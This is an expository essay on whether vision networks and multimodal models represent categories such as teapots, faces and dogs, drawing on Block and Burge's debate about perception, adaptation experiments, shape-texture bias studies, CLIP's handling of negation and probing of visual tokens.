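If two properties are present in exactly the same images of a dataset, a network's measured accuracy at detecting them is equal, because each answer is scored the same way for both. Training a probe on either property also produces the same weights, since the images and labels are identical. Adding more images won't distinguish the properties unless they differ on at least one of the new images.

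### An example with teapots

Suppose a researcher looks for a teapot feature in two networks, A and B, using 500 photographs of teapots and 500 of plates, bowls and vases. Every teapot has a visible spout and handle, and none of the other objects does. In each network, the researcher finds a feature that responds to 480 of the teapots and 15 of the other objects. Each feature is therefore 96.5% accurate both as a detector of teapots and as a detector of things with a spout and handle.

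The researcher then collects 100 photographs of teapots whose spouts and handles have broken off, and 100 of watering cans, which have both. Finally, the researcher removes the feature from the activations and runs the later layers again.

| Test (invented numbers) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to broken teapots | 12 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Responds to watering cans | 88 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
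| Accuracy on these 200 as a teapot detector | 12% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on these 200 as a spout-and-handle detector | 88% | 12.5% |
| "Teapot" score for a teapot, before and after removal | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.90, 0.40 |
| "Watering can" score for a watering can, before and after removal | 0.85, 0.45 | 0.85, 0.84 |

The new photographs distinguish the two descriptions, because the feature responds to spouts and handles in network A but not in network B. The intervention shows that both networks use their feature to recognise teapots, but only A also uses it to recognise watering cans. If the researcher had looked only at the "teapot" score, the intervention would have given the same result in both networks and would not have shown which description fits each one.

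The researcher couldn't yet conclude that B's feature represents teapots, because it might respond to any round pot with a lid. The researcher could test this with sugar bowls. If the feature ignores them, it might still respond to any round pot with a lid and a hole in its side. Each test can rule out a particular cluster, but the researcher will eventually reach one that is recognitionally coextensive with being a teapot for network B.

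Intervening on an earlier layer can show what a feature that responds to teapots depends on. Suppose suppressing everything that responds to spouts lowers the feature's strength for an ordinary teapot from 5.0 to 0.9 in network A, but only to 4.2 in network B. The feature would then depend heavily on spouts in A, while spouts would be one of several signs of a teapot in B. But even a network whose teapot feature depended entirely on low-level features could still represent more than those features, because any system has to use some features to detect a teapot.

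### Adaptation to faces

Block faces the same problem with people, whose visual systems he can't edit. He uses adaptation, a change in how things look after long exposure to something else. If you watch a river for a while and then look at the bank, the bank seems to move the other way. The exposure makes motion in the river's direction harder to detect, which biases vision towards the opposite direction. The psychologist John Frisby called adaptation the "psychophysicists' microelectrode" because it alters the activity of one system in the brain, much as an electrode would.

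Faces produce a similar effect. After people stare at a fearful face for a minute, a face halfway between fear and anger looks angry, and after they stare at an angry face, it looks fearful. The effect weakens somewhat but persists when the two pictures differ in low-level properties. Block takes this as initial evidence that vision represents expressions, since only a very contrived cluster of low-level properties could otherwise explain the effect.

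Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010) designed an experiment to measure how much of an aftereffect is specific to faces. They moved the eyes up or down in pictures of faces, which changes the proportions of the T formed by the eyes, nose and mouth. Moving the crossbar of a letter T makes almost exactly the same change. Participants stared at a face or a T for four seconds, then judged whether another face or T was longer or shorter than normal. The aftereffect is that a shape tends to look short when it follows a long one.

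A T should affect a face as much as another face does if vision handles faces like any other shape, and not at all if it handles them only as faces. When all the stimuli were upside down, the aftereffects were nearly the same whichever stimuli were used, and only 8% of the effect was specific to faces, compared with 55% when everything was upright. Block concludes that representations specific to faces play a slightly larger part in seeing an upright face than representations of general shape do. He admits that one such result can't rule out every low-level difference, such as which way the eyebrows curve.

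Other experiments suggest that upright faces are less special. According to *Visual adaptation and face perception*, a review, the first tests found aftereffects of similar strength for upright and inverted faces, with little transfer between the two. Researchers could produce opposite aftereffects for the two orientations at once, but they could do the same with faces tilted 90 degrees to the left and to the right, so the difference between upright and inverted can't fully explain the result. *Examining the Impact of Human Face Stimulus on Shape-Contrast Effects* found that realistic faces altered the apparent shape of what followed more than simple drawings did, but that turning them upside down made no significant difference. These studies measured different effects from those Susilo and colleagues measured, so they don't contradict the 55% figure, but they are a reason not to treat it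 as a general measure of how much of face perception is high-level.

The transfer also depends on whether the face is famous. Hills and Lewis (2012), in *FIAEs in Famous Faces are Mediated by Type of Processing*, studied aftereffects on the perceived identity of faces. Adapting to an upright face had no effect on inverted ones. But with famous faces, adapting to an inverted face did affect upright ones, and unfamiliar faces showed a different pattern. A single division between a face system for upright faces and a shape system for inverted ones would not predict these results.

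### Burge's generic shapes

Burge thinks Block is probably right that vision represents faces, but he objects that adaptation can't show this. Vision represents something as a face only by representing its shape, texture or motion. If adaptation alters the representation of the shape, whatever depends on that representation changes too, whether it is part of vision or something that thought adds later. For example, Burge expects piano experts to adapt to the shapes that distinguish one type of piano from another, although he doesn't think their vision represents pianos.

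To explain how shape could play such a large role, Burge distinguishes two kinds of low-level attributive. A specific one represents the exact shape that something appears to have, such as a tube of a certain size and curve that tapers at both ends. A generic one groups many specific shapes, such as all those by which a person would recognise a banana. The generic attributive for faces covers every specific shape that would lead a person to see a face at a given time. It can include partly hidden faces and rough sketches, and it changes as the person learns.

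Burge can therefore explain the 55% without treating the representation of a face as a cause of adaptation. An upright face shares some of its geometry with a T, but the rest consists of shapes typical of faces, and adaptation to those shapes would not transfer to or from a T. *Face Distortion Aftereffects Evoked by Featureless First-Order Stimulus Configurations* gives his position some support because, as its title indicates, even featureless arrangements can make faces look distorted. But the paper also reviews evidence that face aftereffects survive changes in size, position and viewpoint, so the shapes involved must be abstract.

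Burge thinks a test could distinguish a generic shape attributive from the representation of a face, even if the two had previously applied to the same things. If someone learned that a configuration that normally looks like a face was not a face, they would stop representing it as a face but would keep representing the configuration.

This test works well for beliefs, but it is less clear whether it works for vision. A wall socket can look like a face to someone who knows perfectly well that it is a socket. Burge could say that only the generic shape attributive is still active. Someone who thinks that vision represents faces could say that vision still wrongly represents a face, even though the viewer believes it is a socket. Both descriptions fit the socket's persistent look, so the test can show that a judgement has changed without showing what vision represented before or after.

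### Block's appeal to simplicity

Block later replied that scientists should explain similar effects by similar causes. His best example concerns number rather than faces. Anobile and colleagues (2016) asked people to tap a finger quickly or slowly and then judge how many dots or flashes they saw. People saw fewer after tapping quickly and more after tapping slowly. The effect was nearly the same size for dots, which appeared all at once, and flashes, which came one after another. Tapping on the right affected only what people saw on the right.

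Taps, dots and flashes have few low-level properties in common, so separate low-level explanations would make it a coincidence that they affect one another to the same degree. A single representation of number explains this. Green has suggested that touch and vision might have separate representations of number that influence each other. Block answers that this does not explain why the effects are so similar. The effects also occur on only one side, which makes it unlikely that people were merely judging differently, because a general change in judgement should affect both sides.

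Block applies the same reasoning to faces. A high-level representation for upright faces would explain why adapting to a T affects them much less than inverted faces, so a critic has to find a low-level explanation. Stephen Yamamoto suggested that vision might store a template for upright faces that interferes with adaptation. Block replies that vision would then need a separate template for every size, angle and kind of lighting, and that a template could just as well contain high-level properties.

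Recordings from monkeys have raised a similar dispute. Chang and Tsao (2017) found that cells in face areas of the monkey brain respond to combinations of 50 measurements, from which the researchers could work out which face the monkey was seeing. The philosopher Christopher Hill concluded that low-level features are enough. But Chang and Tsao measured shape by placing 58 markers by hand on the eyes, hairline and other parts of each face. Block objects that these parts are high-level features too, so the result describes some high-level features in terms of others.

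The appeal to simplicity is convincing for number, where the low-level properties differ. It is weaker for faces, because Burge can answer Block's question about the T. If people have learned to group the shapes of upright faces, those shapes will have their own adaptation, which inverted faces will not share. The experiment is good evidence that people process upright faces in a special way, but they could still be doing so by grouping shapes.

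### Patches, textures and outlines

An ordinary classifier has no equivalent of staring, because a trained network's weights stay fixed. Researchers instead change the picture so that the object appears without some of its usual features.

One way to test whether a network relies on shape is to remove information about how an object's parts are arranged. As Wichmann and Geirhos describe, Brendel and Bethge trained a network called BagNet that could use only small patches of each photograph, with no information about how they fitted together. It could not represent overall shape, yet it behaved much like several standard networks, including in the errors it made. This shows that high accuracy on ImageNet photographs is poor evidence that a network uses shape, because patches of fur or feathers are often enough to identify the category. It does not prove that the standard networks ignored shape.

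Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used a program that gives one picture the style of another to combine shapes from 160 pictures with textures from 48, making images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and answered almost entirely by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet classified the images by texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design. When the researchers tested 52 networks in 2021, CLIP and some others relied more on shape than earlier networks had, but still much less than people did.

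The usual score from this test, called shape bias, is

$$B_{\text{shape}} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where the two counts are the images classified by shape and by texture. Images classified as anything else drop out. As Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out, a network that answers by shape for 8% of images and by texture for 2% gets the same score as one that does so for 80% and 20%.

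This problem is serious in practice. The test counts only answers from a short list of categories, so a network that would have answered "rabbit" may get credit for "cat". When Kim, Lee and colleagues counted answers from all the categories of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, average accuracy fell from 20% to 4% for shape and from 30% to 21% for texture. These averages give a shape bias of 40% with the short list and 16% with the full one. People also had trouble with the images. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

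The score can also change for reasons that have little to do with shape. In the standard images, the texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background and found that shape bias changed, although the object's outline stayed the same. A network's preference for texture may therefore partly reflect how much of the picture the texture fills.

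Newer training methods may reduce the reliance on texture. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) claims that a network learns to use shape if its training images imitate what a developing child sees. But it measures this with the standard formula, so the result needs confirmation from a test that measures shape and texture separately. Kim, Lee and colleagues propose such a test, with 6,000 images that each contain only a shape or only a texture. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can evidently use both.

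Even a network that relied entirely on shape would not necessarily represent categories. An outline is a feature that accompanies a cat, just as fur is, and a china cat has the same outline. The texture experiments rule out one cluster of low-level features but not others, as with the sugar bowls in the teapot example.

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machines Really See Objects in Images?*, tried to build a test that networks could not pass by using local features alone. They placed a square outline in random black and white dots and trained networks to tell a complete outline from one with one pixel of the wrong colour. In small images the networks were right more than 99% of the time, but above a certain size their accuracy dropped to about 50%, or chance. With 40,000 training images of each kind, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, failed on images 209 pixels across or larger,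 and the largest vision transformer failed on images 68 pixels across or larger. The networks could detect the outline, since they had no trouble telling a square from dots alone. Peng and colleagues conclude that the networks had not learned what a complete square is.

That conclusion goes too far. The square was always in the middle, so a network could solve the task by checking whether every pixel along the outline had the same colour as its neighbours. The failures show that the networks did not learn this rule when the outline had about 400 pixels. Success would not have shown much about concepts either, because "the outline is complete" and "no pixel in the outline differs from its neighbours" agree on every test image, so no score could show which a network had learned.

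### Faces turned upside down

Turning a picture upside down changes none of its colours and leaves every part of the object in place, but it makes faces much harder for people to recognise. This inversion effect is usually larger for faces than for other objects, and psychologists have often taken it as a sign that the brain handles faces by a special mechanism.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found the inversion effect in networks trained to recognise faces. They also found that a network trained to recognise cars did worse with upside-down cars, and that networks trained on inverted faces did worse with upright ones. They concluded that the computations behind face recognition may not be so special. Similarly, a man born with his head oriented upside down detects and recognises inverted faces better than upright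 ones.

Experience accounts for much of the advantage in recognising upright faces over inverted ones. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on collections of two to 300,000 upright photographs of white adults, then tested whether each network could tell if two new photographs showed the same person. With more training, performance improved steadily on upright faces but levelled off at a low level on inverted ones. Children show a similar pattern as they grow up.

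The networks' skill was also limited to faces like the ones in training. Guy and colleagues measured it by how often a network rated a pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a pair showing different people. With fewer than ten training images, this figure was 0.016 higher for white faces than for Asian faces. With tens of thousands, it was 0.175 higher. A description of the network's features such as "upright faces of the kind seen in training" would have fitted the results better than "face features", the label a researcher might have chosen after testing only upright white faces.

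Researchers disagree about whether a network has to train on faces. According to Vision Sciences Society's *The development of categorical object representations*, Dobs's work shows that networks need both experience of faces and training in telling them apart before they behave like people. But *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports inversion effects for faces in five networks trained on objects, four of which had no such effect for objects. All five also tended to classify objects with face-like patterns as faces. The disagreement may come partly from the tasks, since the networks trained on objects only had to detect faces, while Dobs and colleagues were interested in identifying individual faces.

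These results weaken an inference from Susilo's experiment. If a network can acquire an inversion effect for cars by learning to tell upright cars apart, a system that treats upright faces specially may represent a familiar group of shapes rather than faces. The shapes can be quite complex. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole, 2024) reports that changing the distance between the eyes, or between the nose and mouth, altered the responses of face-trained networks more than replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. But the distance between the eyes is also part of a face's geometry, so this finding fits Burge's generic shapes as well as a representation of faces.

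Researchers could use face-like patterns on objects to run a version of Burge's correction test on networks. Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained networks on different combinations of face and object tasks to study why people see faces in objects such as sockets. A researcher could show such a network only the face-like part of a picture, then the whole socket. If one feature became weaker once the whole socket was visible and another stayed the same, the first would be a better candidate for representing faces and the second for representing their geometry.

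### Whether training history can decide

If a feature's current behaviour fits several descriptions, we could say that it represents whatever property led training to produce it. People labelled the training photographs "teapot" because they showed teapots, so on this view the feature would represent teapots even if it now responds just as strongly to watering cans.

This proposal would help with the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made well known. Suppose a symbol stands for whatever causes it. If both dogs and foxes seen at dusk cause it, then it stands for dogs or foxes at dusk. Applying it to a fox would then be correct, and the symbol could never misrepresent anything. A theory of representation needs a reason to say that the symbol stands for dogs and that applying it to foxes is a mistake. Training history provides one, because foxes at dusk played no part in producing the symbol.

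Training history can settle whether a network was trained to respond to teapots or to spouts if the training images include exceptions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people labelled 1,000 teapots "teapot", including 10 with no visible spout. Training rewarded the network for responding to teapots in all 1,000 cases but for responding to spouts in only 990. If the network ignores the 10 without a visible spout, one can reasonably say that it has learned its task imperfectly.

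If the training images contain no exceptions, a network's training history cannot distinguish a category from a feature that always accompanies it, and neither can its accuracy. If every teapot had a spout, every image that rewarded a response to teapots also rewarded a response to spouts. Similarly, the networks of Guy and colleagues saw only upright faces in training, so their history fits "face" and "upright face" equally well. People would have called a spoutless teapot a teapot if the collection had contained one, because of their own concept of a teapot. This does not apply to an encoder trained on images alone, since nobody told it what counts as a teapot.

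Another difficulty is that the labels set a standard for the network's final answer but not for each feature inside it. As with CLIP's finance unit and the piggy bank, network A's feature may correctly detect the spout on a watering can even if the final answer is wrong. We can't tell from the history of the labels which part of the network is wrong.

Burge's account of faces makes the difficulty worse. He says that faces, and people's reactions to them, explain both why vision groups certain shapes together and why we have representations of faces. If so, the same history produced both the generic shape attributive and the representation of a face. We therefore can't tell which of the two a representation is just by knowing that it exists because of faces.

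### Why teapots are harder than faces

Faces have mattered throughout human evolution, so vision plausibly evolved a way to represent them. The same argument can't be made for teapots. Block and Burge's doubts about a perceptual attributive for teacups apply equally to teapots.

Block can still allow that we see teapots in an ordinary sense. He distinguishes primary seeing, in which vision applies one of its own attributives to an object, from secondary seeing, which combines such attributives with concepts. He introduced the distinction after Timothy Williamson asked whether a person can see New College, an Oxford college. A person can see it in the secondary sense, by seeing walls and towers and judging what they belong to. Similarly, a person could see a round shape with a spout and handle, but would need a concept to see it as a teapot.

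A network with a reliable teapot feature does not refute this view of human vision, because the network might have only what Burge calls a generic shape attributive. Its feature would then group the shapes people use to recognise teapots, and the word "teapot" would come from the people who labelled the photographs or the researcher who named the feature. Both features in the worked example fit this description, although B's follows teapots much more closely.

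But the reasons for doubting that human vision has an attributive for teapots do not carry over to networks. Evolution did not limit what a network can learn, and a network trained on labels may have been trained on as many teapots as dogs. Burge also says that the grouping of face shapes cannot be explained without reference to faces. One could say the same about teapots if a label-trained network groups a tall silver pot with a squat clay one. The two look quite different, but both are used for making tea. A network that had learned only to group similar shapes would have been unlikely to group them.

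The explanation has to include the people who knew what the pots were for, as well as the teapots themselves. The network's only information about use is what its photographs show. A photograph of a solid china ornament shaped like a teapot can have exactly the same pixels as a photograph of a real one, and the network will respond to both in the same way. Someone who knows what a teapot is can try to pour water into the ornament, find that it doesn't hold any, and stop calling it a teapot.

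Wax faces fool human vision too, yet most people who think that vision represents faces do not conclude that it represents only face-like surfaces. So the ornament alone can't show that the network fails to represent teapots. Comparing an encoder trained on labels with one trained only on images would tell us more. If only the label-trained encoder grouped the silver and clay pots together and kept both apart from watering cans, its grouping would depend on the labels people had added to the photographs. If both encoders did so, the shapes of teapots would have more in common than they seem to, and we could explain what either encoder had learned without mentioning tea.

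## Testing whether a network's category feature works as a concept

Even if researchers could rule out fur, outlines and everything else that accompanies dogs, and so establish that a feature in a network represents dogs, that feature might still be either a perceptual attributive or a concept. As with Burge's round plates, both can apply to exactly the same things and differ only in their roles, so no photograph can distinguish them.

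To test whether a feature works as a concept, researchers have to examine how the rest of the network uses it. Philosophers have associated concepts with four abilities that researchers can look for in a network. A concept can recombine with other representations, be negated or joined to another concept with "or", be used when the thing it represents is absent, and form part of a premise in an inference.

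### Turning philosophical criteria into tests

The philosopher Gareth Evans held that thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine freely, which he called the generality constraint. Anyone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry must also be able to think that the dog is hungry and that the cat is asleep. To test for this ability, a researcher can train a network on some combinations and test it on the rest. But perception also recombines features, since a person who has seen brown dogs and white cats can easily see a white dog. Success is therefore better evidence of a concept if no picture could show the combination, as with a dog that belongs to a dentist.

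The test of negation and disjunction is whether the system can ever combine the representation with "not" or "or", which Block thinks perception cannot do. Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because infants and animals seem to reason with very little logic.

The test of absence comes from Beck's *Between Perception and Thought*, which separates perception from cognition by what sustains a mental state. Light on the retina sustains vision, so people can't see in the dark, but they can still think, remember and imagine. Block has objected that a simple judgement based on perception depends on the stimulus just as much as the perception does. Beck answers that the judgement needs the stimulus only to get started. Someone who looks at Times Square and then closes her eyes can keep in mind the judgements she formed.

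Quilty-Dunn objected that this criterion rules out concepts in vision by definition. In later work with Casey O'Callaghan, Beck applies the criterion to capacities instead. A capacity belongs to perception if it can operate while depending on a stimulus, and to cognition if it can operate without one. Some capacities belong to both, such as the one a person uses both to watch a sofa go through a doorway and to imagine it doing so.

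Passing this test shows that a capacity is cognitive, but not that it involves concepts. Beck gives the example of the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar and has to time its visits. If a flower refills at 2 units an hour and the bird emptied it three hours ago, the flower should now hold 6 units. The bird isn't perceiving the flower, which is out of sight, but Beck thinks the bird could do this calculation with approximate magnitudes, without propositional thought.

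Testing whether a representation can serve as a premise comes closest to Block's definition of a concept. The representation has to lead to conclusions that go beyond the picture, as when the woman in the kitchen sees a dog and concludes that it shouldn't have the chocolate on the table. In a network, a researcher could replace the dog feature with a cat feature and check whether the conclusion changes to match. Without this intervention, a correct answer might have come from something other than the feature, such as the wording of the question.

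### From output scores to comparisons

A classifier whose dog feature feeds only its output scores fails all four tests, since nothing in the network can combine the feature with "hungry" or reason from it. The softmax makes the categories compete for a fixed total probability, which is different from negating any of them. A probability of 0.94 for "dog" leaves only 0.06 for all the other categories, so if the dog is lying on a sofa, a high score for "dog" lowers the probability of "sofa" even though the sofa is there.

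When an encoder has learned from images alone, nothing outside it uses its features until somebody attaches another component, so most of the tests can apply only to the combined system. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied such systems in *Beyond the Doors of Perception* by further training several pretrained vision transformers, including DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, to compare objects.

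In the easier task, each picture contained two small objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours. The network had to answer "same" if the objects matched in both shape and colour, and "different" otherwise. In the harder task, each picture contained two pairs of objects. The network had to answer "same" if both pairs matched or if neither did, and "different" if only one did. Children under six struggle with the harder task. CLIP and DINOv2 got at least 97% of new pictures right in both tasks.

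Lepori and colleagues found two stages of processing in these networks, which they call perceptual and relational. In the first half of the CLIP network, self-attention mostly moved information between patches of the same object. It then began to move information between the two objects of a pair and, in the harder task, between the pairs.

To find out what the perceptual stage produced, they exchanged parts of the activations between pictures. If $h$ is the vector for a blue square, $h'$ is the vector for a red object in another picture, and the matrix $P$ keeps only the part that carries colour, the exchange replaces $h$ with

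$$(I-P)\,h + P\,h'$$

The result has the square's shape and the other object's colour. If the first picture contained a red square and a blue square, a successful exchange changes the network's answer from "different" to "same". Such exchanges worked for both colour and shape in the early layers. This is good evidence that the network uses separate representations of shape and colour that can be recombined, but a perceptual system could have those too.

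The relational stage is harder to describe as perception. Lepori and colleagues trained a probe to tell whether a pair matched, which gave them one direction for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to the activations for a matching pair reliably made the network treat the pair as different, whatever its shapes and colours. Adding the direction that already fitted the pair had little effect. In later layers, the probe could still detect the relation, but adding the opposite direction no longer reliably changed the network's answer.

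In the harder task, the network also has to combine two such results. Let $a$ be 1 if one pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for the other pair. The right answer is "same" exactly when $a = b$. No weighted sum $w_1 a + w_2 b$ with a single threshold $t$ can produce this answer, because it would have to satisfy

$$0 > t, \quad w_1 + w_2 > t, \quad w_1 < t, \quad w_2 < t$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$, and adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 < 2t$. These contradict each other, so the later layers must do something more complex than add up evidence. They compute "if and only if" from two intermediate results, which comes close to drawing a conclusion from premises.

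But the network learned this step through long training on a single task. A person who can think that two things are the same can use that thought to answer many kinds of questions, and the experiment doesn't test whether the network can. The network's comparison is also less general than we would expect if it had a concept of sameness. When Lepori and colleagues replaced the colours or shapes of both objects with invented vectors, the network often answered correctly if the vectors were sums of familiar ones. It did worse with averages of familiar ones and failed completely with random vectors. The failure with random vectors isn't decisive, since people also can't compare things they can't represent.

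Pretraining mattered a great deal, since a vision transformer trained from scratch on the harder task was right only 50.1% of the time, which is chance. Lepori and colleagues then rewarded it for separating shape from colour and for attending within objects before comparing them. Accuracy on new pictures rose to 94.1% with both rewards but stayed below 55% with either one alone. The network with both rewards reached 77.4% on combinations of shape and colour missing from training, so it could recombine what it had learned, but not as freely as Evans's constraint requires.

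### Captions that contain "no"

Unlike the other networks, a model trained to match images with captions receives words such as "no" and "not". CLIP, one such model, turns the image into one vector and the caption into another, and scores the match by how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If its text encoder handled negation properly, the caption "a kitchen with no dog" would score higher with a photograph of an empty kitchen than with one of a kitchen with a dog in it.

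*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models handle negation, using NegBench, a set of about 79,000 examples. In one task, the model has to find pictures that fit a description such as "a beach with no people". In another, it chooses among four captions that differ in what they affirm or deny. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice task, and the best CLIP-type model in the main comparison scored 39%.

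On one collection of photographs, CLIP answered 82% of questions correctly when the correct answer affirmed something, but only 3% when it was a negation. Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP gives nearly the same vector to a caption and its negation, which helps explain why the second score is so far below chance. Suppose a photograph of a dog scores 0.30 with "this image includes a dog". It might then score 0.29 with "this image does not include a dog" and only 0.18 with "this image does not include a cat". The last caption is true, but it mentions something that isn't in the picture, so it scores lower than the false caption, which mentions the dog.

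The matching score allows negation. If dogs correspond to a direction in the image vectors, a caption vector pointing the opposite way would favour pictures without dogs. A more complex caption, such as "a dog or a cat, but not both", is harder. It poses the same problem as the two pairs of objects, with the answers reversed, and no weighted sum of a dog feature and a cat feature can solve it. The image vector would need a separate component for that combination, and the encoder would have to compute it without access to the caption.

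CLIP's training captions contain few negations, since people rarely mention what a photograph doesn't show. Alhamoud and colleagues trained it further on about 30 million captions that also mentioned absent objects. CLIP's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about COCO, a standard collection of photographs, rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, and to 54.4% when they added training on multiple-choice questions. Further training on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%, so the improvement came from the negations. But 54.4% is still a poor score, and a larger encoder did not help.

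ConCLIP, a model that other researchers had trained specifically on negation, failed in a different way. It separated affirmative captions from negative ones but gave nearly the same vector to all the negative ones, so it barely distinguished "no dog" from "no cat". A concept has to keep its content when it combines with "not", but ConCLIP's vectors for negative captions kept almost none of it.

These failures show more about CLIP's text side than about the image side's dog feature. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, located parts of the text encoder that process negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that CLIP's vectors for "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" are close together but still look separable. The text side may encode "not" in a way that has little effect on the matching score. The failures show that CLIP as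 a whole rarely negates the image feature successfully, but they don't show that the feature itself is unsuitable for negation.

Newer models of this type have improved only modestly. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) still describes negation as unresolved after several attempts at special training. The best model in *HANCLIP* (2026) ranked the right picture first for 46.29% of descriptions containing a negation, up from 43.75% before the paper's new method.

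Models that pass the picture to a language model also have trouble with negation, even though language models have far more practice with "not". In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) gave 20 such models 7,379 questions with two possible answers. The models did much worse on negated questions than on the originals. As models grew larger, performance on the negated questions first fell and then rose. This suggests that size may eventually solve the problem, but the study is from May 2025 and doesn't cover newer models.

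### What a language model uses from a picture

In a typical multimodal model, a small network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors into the kind of vectors a language model receives for words. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" together with a question. If asked whether the animal in the photograph can eat chocolate, the model can correctly answer that it shouldn't. It may be using "that is a dog" as a premise, but the correct answer doesn't show that the encoder's dog feature contributed, because the language model could have relied on what it learned about the questions people usually ask and their answers.

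Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared what an encoder's activations make possible with what the full model answers. Most of their tasks required the model to match points or objects across pictures. To read the answer from the encoder, they compared the relevant vectors and chose the most similar pair, without any training. For judging which of two objects was nearer, they trained a separate component to estimate depth. They then asked the full model the same questions in words, with and without the real picture. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the results were:

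| Task | Answer read from the encoder | Full model | Full model with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match similar parts of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same use | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Say which object is nearer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

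On several tasks, the full model did no better with the picture than without it. Fu and colleagues kept the encoder's weights fixed, so training the full model did not damage the encoder. They could also read the answers from the visual tokens in most of the language model's layers. On most tasks, training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or projector by the same amount. The language model evidently received the information but failed to use it.

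The comparison is slightly unfair to the full model. When Fu and colleagues read an answer from the encoder, they had already decided which vectors to compare and what to do with the result, while the full model had to work this out from the question. But that difference matters for this test, because it means the researchers used the features to reach a conclusion and the system containing them did not.

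In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in two models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They asked the models about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether its visual tokens contained evidence of both the object and the right answer. They estimated that the tokens contained both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

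Since a probe can be wrong, they also calculated a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors in which the model had the evidence. The evidence is then missing in a share $1-\mu$ of errors. If the probe finds nothing in a share $q$ of those cases, it finds nothing in at least $(1-\mu)q$ of all the errors. Writing $m$ for the share of errors in which it finds nothing, we get

$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{m}{q}$$

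Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so Veikherman and colleagues replaced it with the rate at which the probe finds nothing after they add noise to the object. They assumed that this rate is no larger than $q$. For example, if the probe finds nothing in 15% of errors without noise and in 60% with noise, the model must have had the evidence in at least 75% of its errors. The lower bounds they found were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

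They also increased the language model's attention to the part of the picture containing the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their explanation, although most errors remained. The questions were about properties such as being yellow or wooden, so we can't tell from this result how often a model fails to use the information that something is a dog.

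Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern across three models and twelve benchmarks. They could read evidence for the right answer from intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers. When they gradually blurred the images, many answers stayed the same throughout and still counted as correct, so a high score on such a benchmark may depend little on visual detail.

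Language models do sometimes make good use of what an encoder supplies. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) reduced how much the visual vectors could draw on one another in three models built on CLIP, and the language model largely made up for the loss. In these cases, the language model seems to do part of the recognition itself, instead of just receiving a finished category.

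Two other results bear more directly on the remaining tests. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue that to answer a factual question about a picture, a model has to form a representation of what is shown and then recall facts about it. Many multimodal models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on, which the paper attributes to the representation forming too late. A model may recognise a dog and know that chocolate is bad for dogs, yet fail to connect the two.

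*A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines models from the Qwen and Pixtral families on tasks that researchers can present as either a picture or text. The models did better with the picture, but according to the paper's full title they fail to use their visual representations for text. This resembles failing Beck's test, because the visual capacity contributes little without a picture. The failure may not be permanent, since a form of further training can help, according to the title.

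### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Some of these gaps have closed after suitable training. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) found that multimodal models were much worse than CLIP at naming the objects in photographs, even when they used CLIP as their encoder. They did best on the categories that were most common in their training data, and with enough examples they matched the best classifiers. Similarly, *DepthLM* found that further training on text answers made a multimodal model as accurate as specialised vision models at estimating distances, without any change to its design.

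However, the gap remains in many open models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined six, including Qwen3-VL, which is newer than the models Veikherman and colleagues tested. Qwen3-VL responded very little to changes in 83 of 200 pictures. Such comparisons require access to a model's activations, so researchers can rarely make them for the strongest commercial models.

*Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that a model may favour certain answers, such as "A" in a multiple-choice question, regardless of what it has represented. If correcting for this bias closes the gap, the problem was only in how the model chose its answer. The results with further training suggest that the gap as a whole reflects what particular models have learned to do with visual features, and doesn't show that such features are unsuitable for reasoning.

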